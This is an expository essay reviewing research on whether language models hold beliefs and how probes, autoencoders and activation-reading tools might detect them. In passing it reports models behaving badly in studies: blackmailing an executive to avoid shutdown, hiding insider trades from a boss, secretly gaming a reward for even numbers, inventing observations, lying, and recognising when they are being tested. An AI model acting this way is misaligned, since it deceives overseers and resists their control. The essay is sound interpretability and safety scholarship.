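All these methods treat a model's answers as a guide to what it takes to be true. Smith and colleagues describe several situations in which the answers are not such a guide. In one test prompt, a model plays a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that they were, and described its own stiff posture and steady voice as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed any of this. When asked, most of the models they tested judged such prompts much less realistic than prompts from real users.

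Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's beliefs about itself. This is reasonable, but a model that had learned to obey plain statements about its identity might behave the same way. If a model contradicts a belief it expressed in another conversation, it may be lying, playing a part or responding to new information.

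We usually have a fair idea of what an animal's goal is, and Smith and colleagues mention feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Researchers disagree about what language models want, if anything. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a user says that he is making a biological weapon, asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, and demands a single letter in reply. He adds that only a correct answer will help him. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer, which looks like an attempt to mislead him. But it frequently went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which a competent deceiver would not do. Smith and colleagues think it may have been trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to give one letter. We could not have told from the wrong letter alone whether the model was trying to refuse, trying to deceive the user, or ignorant of the answer.

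Finally, nearly all of a chatbot's actions are statements. If a person says that a bridge is safe but takes a long detour to avoid it, the detour is usually better evidence of what they believe. If a chatbot says in one conversation that there is milk and in another that there is none, it has no comparable action to show which statement it believes. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study do not fully avoid this problem, because the model only chooses a written option and no patient is tested as a result.

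### Agents that act

An agent that uses tools, such as a program that writes and runs code or orders groceries, can act in ways that conflict with what it says. Smith and colleagues think such agents may provide clearer evidence of what they believe. If a household assistant tells a family that there is plenty of milk and then orders six more cartons, the order gives us a reason to doubt what it said.

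Actions do not always show what a system believes, however. *TuringSpace* (2026) examines models that solve interactive puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out automated visitors. In one puzzle, a model has to predict where a falling block will land. It concludes correctly which cell the block will land in, but submits the cell it chose at the start because it is unsure how far the block falls. Its goal is fairly clear, so we can use the triangle to infer that it had more confidence in its first choice, despite what it had just written. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution and still rejected it. It invented an observation in 86 per cent of these attempts and submitted its answer blindly in 81 per cent. An answer submitted blindly is poor evidence of what the model believes.

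Having tools doesn't prevent role-play either. In a well-known test, a model acts as a trading agent called Alpha, receives an insider tip, and can trade on it and then hide this from its boss. Smith and colleagues point out that the prompt assigns the model this role, so its trades may show what Alpha is supposed to believe rather than what the model itself believes. More realistic settings reduce this problem but make it harder to say why an agent acted as it did. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have believed that a monitor was watching for mentions of nationality, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording without representing the monitor.

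Tools help most when researchers can also control the agent's surroundings. The family could give the assistant a budget and the job of keeping milk in for coffee, then vary what the camera sees over several weeks. They could leave a jug of milk, a white carton of juice, a puddle of milk, or a carton with two spoonfuls in it. If the assistant bought milk whenever there was only juice or a puddle, and none when there was a full jug, its state would probably represent neither white cartons nor the mere presence of milk. But the family can design a test to distinguish two possible contents only if they have thought of both. If the assistant's state tracked some combination of door openings, temperature and time of day, they might never create the conditions that would reveal it.

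## Can probes find a belief in a proposition the researcher has named?

A researcher with access to the assistant's activations does not have to infer its beliefs from what it buys. She can give its language model the sentence "There is milk in the refrigerator" and look for an internal sign that the model takes the sentence to be true. Nobody knows in advance which of the model's many thousands of activations matter, so she trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from them. Since she has to supply the sentences, she can use a truth probe only to test propositions she can already put into words. Finding beliefs that nobody has put into words requires other methods.

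### How to build a truth probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built probes for four small models in the usual way. For the simplest task, they took 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false. They recorded the model's activations at each sentence's final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. In their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence at each of 32 layers.

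They set aside 30 per cent of the sentences for testing. For each of the others, they subtracted the average list from the sentence's own list, which leaves only the differences between sentences. They then trained a classifier of the form

\[ \Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d \]

where \(h_1\) to \(h_d\) are the numbers for one sentence and \(w_1\) to \(w_d\) are weights. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. Suppose there were only two numbers per sentence, and training gave them the weights 2 and −1. A sentence with the numbers 1 and 0.5 would then have \(s = 1.5\) and a probability of 0.82. Researchers call the list of weights a truth direction, because a sentence's probability rises as its activations move in that direction.

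The researcher then tests the probe on the sentences she set aside and on sentences of other kinds. As with Smolin and Wilder's predictions, a common score is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which here means ranking a true sentence above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly scores 0.

A classifier with thousands of weights might find a pattern in almost anything. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and training four kinds of probe on sentences about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four scored 1.0 on the real model. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, though the probes could still be detecting something other than truth.

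Early results were encouraging. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues found candidate truth directions without labels by looking for directions that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported linear probes that worked on topics they had not been trained on. By 2024, many researchers thought that language models had a truth direction and that the right probe could find it.

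### What else goes with truth?

Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann added negations. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

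Negation is only one example of a more general problem. Let \(D\) be the set of sentences that a researcher uses to train and test a probe, let \(T(x)\) say whether a sentence is true, and let \(Q(x)\) say whether it has some other property. If

\[ T(x) = Q(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } D, \]

no score on \(D\) can show which of the two the probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that such coincidences are hard to avoid. Researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and true sentences of this kind are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe for any of these properties would do just as well as a probe for truth.

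One could add sentences on which truth and popular opinion differ, such as common misconceptions. But the labels record what is true, not what the model takes to be true, so if the model shares a misconception, a probe that reads its opinion correctly will count as mistaken. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) make this point in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can check on a map that it is false, but we don't know how the model classifies it, or whether the model has ever encountered Bissau.

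### Does every model have a truth direction?

Bao and colleagues defended the probes against Levinstein and Herrmann by suggesting that they had failed because of the models tested. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker model, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues concluded that not every model has a consistent truth direction, but more capable models tend to represent truth more consistently.

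They set a low standard for success, counting any score above 0.5. They also examined only one layer of each model, the one where true and false sentences were furthest apart. Poulis and colleagues examined every layer and found that the results depended heavily on which one was used. In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other affirmative sentences but got negations almost entirely backwards, ranking true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" below false ones. We would expect this if the probe had detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not".

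In later layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. At layer 7, a direction that reverses its meaning in negated sentences explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, while one that works for both forms explained about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about a third. Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so their choice of layer may explain some of the failures they attributed to the model.

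Even in later layers, the probes did not work on every kind of statement. A probe trained on sentences about two cities scored only 0.57 on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations did carry information about which of these sentences were true. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. Prompt wording mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual sentences, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those for the sentences alone.

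Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got better results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

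The probes scored about the same, roughly 0.55, in a test where the model was told to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement counted as a lie in this test because the user expected a false one. A probe for literal truth should therefore have got every pair the wrong way round and scored close to 0, while a probe for meeting the user's expectations should have scored close to 1. The probes' score fits neither description.

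Yet a single probe trained on all of these cases did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some truth directions that work almost everywhere, some that work for only one kind of sentence, and others in between. A probe's failure on a new kind of sentence therefore doesn't show that no general direction exists. They also warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of lies, because researchers can only train it on the kinds they know about.

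*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models that say the opposite of what they believe. These were 13 "model organisms", models trained to have a particular trait so that researchers can study it. Cooney verified each model's hidden belief in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities did well when a prompt told an ordinary model to lie, and improved with the model's capability, but their performance dropped sharply on the trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

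### Four conditions and how to test them

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use because none of these is enough on its own to identify a belief. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

To test a probe's accuracy, a researcher uses sentences about which the model ought to be right. An interpreter of an unknown language would likewise start with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. The assistant's owners could start with sentences about a full carton and an empty shelf, and leave the puddle for later. The accuracy condition is a starting point, since models can also have false beliefs. A model trained on documents that give the wrong temperature for baking cakes may believe that temperature is right, and the test would count a probe's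 detection of this belief as an error.

Coherence does not require the researcher to know what is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent reading must satisfy

\[ \Pr(\text{even}) + \Pr(\text{odd}) = 1 \]

A probe's reading should also stay the same when only the wording changes, as between "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them, in either order. However, a probe that tracked what is true according to most Westerners would pass many of these tests too.

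Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects. To test this, a researcher trains a probe on cities and tries it on, for example, numbers or job applicants. Poulis and colleagues' results count against a single direction at a single layer working across subjects. But Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is mainly for the researcher's benefit, because without it she cannot read the model's opinion on subjects where she doesn't know the answer. They would accept a more complicated method, such as one that looks in later layers for more complex sentences, if it worked in general. A model that stored geography and arithmetic differently could still have beliefs about both.

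To test for use, a researcher changes the representation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the belief had changed. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If the researcher pushes the model's activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. In the kitchen example, the same change to the milk sentence should lead the assistant to add milk to the order.

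### What the Othello experiments add

The clearest example of such an intervention comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs and turn over the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves, although they never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Using probes, the researchers could tell from its activations which squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc.

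This was still only a correlation. The moves played so far determine the position of every disc, so a probe might recover the position from traces of the moves that the model never used. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could produce, so the model must have been using a representation of the board rather than recalling games it had seen.

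Li and colleagues needed probes more complicated than a single direction. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model's activations encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked well. Li and colleagues had tested the closely related proposition that a disc was black or white, and with a simple probe they would have concluded that the model hardly represented the board.

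The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal after a change to the board, but no equally exact rules determine how a model should respond to a change in belief, because the response also depends on its goals. Researchers who intervene on truth directions therefore usually study a much simpler response, whether the model labels the sentence true or false.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked five models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. They searched for directions in the models' activations that would turn "No" into "Yes" when added for a false statement, and "Yes" into "No" when removed for a true one. A single direction changed at least 98 per cent of the answers in every model. The three larger models also had sets of up to five such directions at right angles to one another, so if these are truth directions, a model can have several.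 Random mixtures of the five changed more than 97 per cent of the answers on average.

But a direction that only made "Yes" more likely would produce both results, since adding it would push the model towards "Yes" and removing it towards "No", whatever the model believed. Yu and colleagues checked that their changes had little effect on answers to unrelated instructions, but those instructions did not call for yes-or-no answers. A better test would be to ask "Is the following statement false?" Adding a direction that represented truth should produce more answers of "No".

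Ying and colleagues instead measured how altering activations along directions they had found earlier changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the odds of the correct answer with those of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of sentence multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 on average. The most general direction multiplied them by about 0.93, making the model slightly worse. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues think the general direction may have done badly because it mixed facts with flattery. Still, the results suggest that uniformity and use can conflict, since the direction most useful for monitoring the model across subjects was not one that the model relied on to answer the questions.

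### Sentences about cities that do not exist

All these probes label every sentence true or false, even one that is neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that they often label such sentences with high confidence. They built a probe with a third category, for sentences that are neither true nor false, and tested it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their sentences were about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the definitions of words. For the third category, they wrote sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

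Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe examines every word of a sentence, since the full stop may not carry all the relevant information. It combines three detectors, one for each category. It classified sentences better than the probes for true and false alone, including on subjects it had not been trained on. The directions for "true" and "false" were not simply opposites. They conclude that models have a third kind of internal signal, distinct from those for true and false.

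This sounds like a way to detect sentences that have no truth conditions, but their definition of "neither" concerns something else. Let \(K\) be what the model has learned, and let \(\zeta\) and \(\xi\) be thresholds for sufficient support. A statement \(\phi\) is neither true nor false for the model if

\[ \Pr(\phi \mid K) < \zeta \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\neg\phi \mid K) < \xi \]

With both thresholds at 0.9, the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars falls into this category, because a sensible model would give it a probability of about one half. Yet the claim has clear truth conditions. The definition therefore picks out claims the model is uncertain about, whether or not there is a fact of the matter.

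The definition may not even pick out the invented cities. Suppose a model has never heard of Bissau but knows there are about 200 countries. If it considers them equally likely, it will give "Bissau is in Congo" a probability of about 0.005 and the negation about 0.995. Under the definition, the statement is then false for the model, although the model knows nothing about the city. The same applies even more strongly to Staakess, since the model has no reason to think there is such a place.

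Philosophers disagree about sentences of this kind. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell held that "The present King of France is bald" is false, because part of what it says is that there is a king of France. In *On Referring* (1950), P. F. Strawson replied that someone who uttered it now would say nothing true or false, because the sentence presupposes that there is a king rather than asserting it. If we treat an invented name as Russell would, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" says that there is exactly one city called Staakess and that it lies in a place called Marbate. The sentence then has clear truth conditions and is false, though someone could make it true by founding such a city.

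Invented definitions such as "Dostab is a scencer" are much better examples of missing truth conditions than the sentence about Staakess. Nobody has given "scencer" a meaning, so there is no property Dostab would need to have for the sentence to be true. But both kinds of sentence have the same label in the study, and a signal common to both is more likely to reflect the unfamiliar words than the lack of truth conditions.

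The design can't exclude this explanation. The sentences in the third category contain invented names, while the others are about real cities, drugs and words, so a detector for unfamiliar names could do well in all three domains. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that altering activations along the "true" direction changed what the models wrote, but they did not report such a test for the "neither" direction. There is good evidence that models distinguish these sentences from ordinary truths and falsehoods. It is less clear that they use the distinction, and the study provides no evidence that the distinction is between falsehood and missing truth conditions.

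### Norminsk and Bikini Bottom

A follow-up, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), examines whether sentences in the third category can disturb a model's judgements about ordinary truths. The study tested 21 models in the same three domains. It compared statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", with statements from familiar fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home, is in the Pacific Ocean.

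In one half of the study, they asked each model whether a true statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", was true, false or neither. They then placed 100 sentences from one of these groups before the question and asked it again. The retraction rate is the share of statements the model judged true the first time but not the second. The table gives the median rate across models in the two domains where the differences were clearest.

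| Sentences placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names spelled like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Only fiction that is true in its story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar names changed the models' answers more than familiar fiction did. Dies and colleagues describe this as models giving up beliefs, but someone who has just read a hundred sentences about places such as Norminsk might reasonably think the next question is part of a game. The researchers also combined the answers "false" and "neither" as "Not True". A model that came to think Surat was not in India would get the same score as one that decided the question had no answer, so these rates can't show whether models distinguish false statements from those with no truth value.

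The other half of the study used probes, and the rates were much lower, at below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for drugs and 8 per cent for definitions. Dies and colleagues changed the labels so that sentences about places like Norminsk counted as true, then trained a new probe on the same activations. They counted a retraction whenever the new probe classified a true statement as "Not True" and the original probe had classified it as true. But the model had stayed the same and had been given no new sentences before the true statement, so it can't have given up a belief.

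The new labels did not follow any distinction between true and false either. In one condition, sentences with invented names spelled like real ones were labelled true, while those with names spelled like fictional ones were not. The low rates show that the activations are arranged so that a probe can fit such labels and still put most ordinary truths on the same side as before. These rates are not comparable with the much higher ones in the other half, where the model received different text. A closer comparison would keep the original probe, place the 100 sentences before the statement about Surat, and test whether the probe's output changed. There is some reason to expect that it would, since Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues (2025) in which adding a premise before a statement could change a probe's classification of it.

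Even the label for fiction is open to question. Dies and colleagues treat the sentence about Bikini Bottom as neither true nor false, because they are interested in truth in the real world. Ying and colleagues label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and their probes for fiction worked on ordinary facts and vice versa. Both choices are defensible. The sentence about Frodo correctly describes the plot in a conversation about Tolkien's novels, but in a conversation about history it would be false, or neither true nor false. If its truth conditions depend on the conversation, the sentence alone does not determine which label is right.

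A better test would separate unfamiliar words from missing truth values. "The word 'Norminsk' has eight letters" is plainly true, even though it contains an invented name. "There is milk in the refrigerator" uses only familiar words, but it may have no definite truth value when the carton holds two spoonfuls. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left out sentences whose truth depends on context because they needed labels that nobody could dispute. If their third signal appeared for the milk sentence in that case but not for the Norminsk sentence, that would be some evidence that a model can distinguish a sentence with no definite truth value from one that merely contains a strange name.

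## Can interpretability read a belief that nobody has put into words?

A probe for "There is milk in the refrigerator" will not reveal that the assistant has instead been tracking how often somebody opens the door. To learn that, a researcher needs a method that produces propositions she has not already thought of. Chalmers calls the ideal version "thought logging". Such a system would take a full description of how a network works, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and output a running list of the network's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move.

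### What a log would contain

The format comes from David Lewis. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and working out from them what Karl believes and wants. Each entry in Lewis's record has five parts:

\[ \langle \text{attitude},\ d,\ t,\ s,\ c \rangle \]

The attitude is belief or desire, \(d\) is its strength, \(t\) is the time, and \(s\) is a sentence that expresses the proposition in context \(c\). Lewis needed the context because a sentence alone may not determine a proposition. "There is milk in the refrigerator" would be one entry when said to somebody who wants coffee and another when said by somebody who has been cleaning. A log of sentences without contexts would not show whether the assistant counts a puddle of milk as milk in the refrigerator.

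No log could be complete, because a single belief, such as the belief that there are eight planets, can bring endless implicit ones with it. Chalmers would therefore log only the active attitudes or the most significant ones, or let researchers query the system. Lewis allowed attitudes to be described only in sentences of our language or Karl's. Chalmers warns that some attitudes may not be expressible in either language, and Lewis's restriction would leave those out.

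Probes trained on one proposition at a time cannot supply such a list, because each needs examples that somebody has labelled true or false. A thousand people and two hundred countries already give 200,000 propositions of the form "X lives in Y". A truth probe also does not detect goals. Chalmers points out that a log made from the reasoning many models write before they answer is likely to omit important attitudes, and he cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models gave false accounts of why they had answered as they did.

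### Concepts without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few ingredients at a time. If \(h\) is the list of activations at one word, the autoencoder approximates it as

\[ h \approx a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_nd_n \]

where each \(d_i\) is a fixed direction and nearly all of the amounts \(a_i\) are zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many ingredients. Nobody labels anything, so the directions can include some that no researcher would have looked for.

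Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 of them active at a time. One unit became active when the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When the researchers amplified that unit, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge.

These are two different kinds of evidence about content. Chalmers divides theories of mental content by whether they rely on information, meaning what a state correlates with, or on use, meaning what the state causes. Both kinds of evidence support the bridge unit's label fairly well, though other bridges can activate it too. But just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. A unit without a label might stand for something humans have no word for, or it might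 stand for nothing. The autoencoder does not separate these cases, because it has to rebuild the activations whatever they represent.

The units that have labels mostly correspond to concepts, which is not enough to identify a belief. If the units for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The units for "milk", "refrigerator" and "empty" could all be active when the assistant judges that the milk has run out, when it judges that the carton isn't empty, or when it is only reading a question about the milk. Even if a unit corresponded to a whole proposition, its activity wouldn't show whether the system believed the proposition or had it as a goal.

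### Joining concepts into propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) addressed the first of these problems with "propositional probes". If a model is given a text saying that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in France, one probe finds the names and another finds the countries. A third compares the activations for each name and each country within the "binding subspace", a small part of the activation space where things that belong together have similar values. If Greg's values there match Italy's and not France's, the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

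This method needs far fewer probes, because one for names and one for countries can together cover every pair. The researchers wrote the texts, so they could check the output against them. The probes still worked when the researchers rewrote the texts as short stories or translated them into Spanish. They also produced the right propositions in some cases where the model answered wrongly, for instance because the text contained a hidden instruction to do so.

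However, the researchers chose what kinds of thing could fill the blanks and how those things were related. A propositional probe can therefore output a sentence that nobody has written before, but only using the vocabulary it was given. It also detects what the model has taken from a text, which the model may not believe. A person can follow a novel in which Greg lives in Italy without believing that Greg exists. Chalmers notes that probing does not readily extend to other attitudes.

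There may also be no single place to look for the whole list. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied models reading about people putting objects into boxes and taking them out. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes on the activations at the final word did not find a consistent record of what all the boxes contained. Perhaps the model works out what a box contains only when it is asked about that box. If so, a log of active judgements would omit most of what the model could correctly answer.

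### Translating activations into sentences

Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the term "activation oracle" for a model that takes another model's activations as part of its input. The oracle's prompt contains a few placeholder words, the number of the layer the activations come from, and a question such as "What does the user want?" The software injects the activations at the placeholders, and the oracle writes an answer.

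The oracle learns from examples in which the right answer is known from the original text, and researchers must hope that it generalises from these. If the oracle does not name a concept, that concept may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. Researchers also cannot rely on how sure an answer sounds. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites findings that the uncertainty in a model's activations does not show up in the confidence it expresses in writing.

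Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train such a translator without known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations \(h\) into a description \(z\). A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

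\[ \lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2 \]

where \(\hat{h}(z)\) is the reconstruction. Both models start as copies of the one under study and first practise on summaries of text, so that the descriptions begin as readable English. After further training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The method has already revealed something nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, and Russian appeared in them well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found the probable cause in the training data, where some questions had been translated into English but their answers had not.

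This is good evidence that the model represented something about Russian and that the verbalizer's mention of it was accurate, but weaker evidence that the model represented the user's first language as Russian. Training on such data would equally favour a state that meant "questions like this one get answers in Russian", which isn't about the user. One could test between the two by telling the model that the user has never spoken Russian and seeing whether it still replied in Russian.

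### What the reconstruction checks

A low reconstruction error means that a description contained enough information for the second model to reconstruct the activations approximately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this measure only compares lists of numbers, so it does not test whether the description was true. A false description will score as well as a true one if the second model can reconstruct the activations from it equally accurately.

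In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) also points out that an explanation is usually compatible with many possible activations, but the reconstructor has to guess one. Suppose an activation is a single number. Under one explanation, it is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Under another, it is 0 three-quarters of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be 2 or −2. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so training does not favor either explanation, even though they describe different situations. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, which slowed the growth of unsupported details.

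Such details are common. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a source that the text did not include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about specifics, and that true claims were more likely to recur from one word to the next. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more on average, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Chen found that unsupported details increased. The two studies used different models, and a detail can be unsupported without being demonstrably false.

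All these checks concern claims about the text, which anybody can read. Claims about what the model thinks can't be checked against anything similar, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed when the belief should have. Their main example was the belief that a conversation is a test. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. They flagged only two of fifty ordinary programming sessions, but both were about designing tests, so in those cases the method may have detected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the conversation was a test.

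Intervening on the model provides better evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the descriptions of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations at one point in the prompt made odd answers more common than adding a random change did. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it cannot have worked only by making the model repeat a word. This supports interpreting the state as being about reward, though a state meaning "the user wants even numbers" might respond to the same edit.

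More training does not reliably make the translations better at revealing what a model has left unsaid. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the translations could reveal knowledge that a model had not expressed, whether a hint had misled it, and whether it had silently made something up. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell with further training.

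### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, start from what a model could say if the occasion arose. They measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at that word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

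\[ J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t \]

Here \(h_{\ell,t}\) is the list of activations at layer \(\ell\) and word \(t\). Multiplying these activations by \(J_\ell\), and then by the weights normally used to choose the next word, ranks words by how strongly the activations tend to make the model produce them, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to produce, rather than what it happens to produce in one text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

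When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time. The same replacement of "France" with "China" could change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, although such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 attempts across sixteen kinds of question.

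These directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, yet they have most of the influence on what it reports. The researchers divided the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

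The model still uses information outside this part. When it continues a text whose lines are all about 46 characters long, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. When it is asked how long the lines are, it answers correctly, and numbers do appear. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changes the answer to 65. The same replacement doesn't affect where the model breaks its lines.

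So a word's absence from the lens does not show that the model cannot express its content. The model had information about line length and could put it into words when a question required it. Whether it believed anything about the lines before the question is harder to say. For representationalists, a belief must be available for drawing inferences, and a state that only determines where to start a new line looks more like a typist's habit. By contrast, when the model had to give the first letter of the number, the number appeared in the lens, and swapping it for another changed the letter.

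Much of what remains outside seems to keep track of grammar, which nobody would call a belief. But Gurnee and colleagues concede that the lens can identify only concepts that have a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss concepts that are spread over many words. Some readouts also make no sense to a human reader, and these might be noise or content that nobody has recognised.

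The lens lists words without showing how they fit together, so even readable words don't settle which proposition the model believes. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words. The model was evidently using something that these words describe, but the words fit "This company is fictional", "These emails are fake" and "Somebody is testing me" about equally well.

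### A translator or a simulator?

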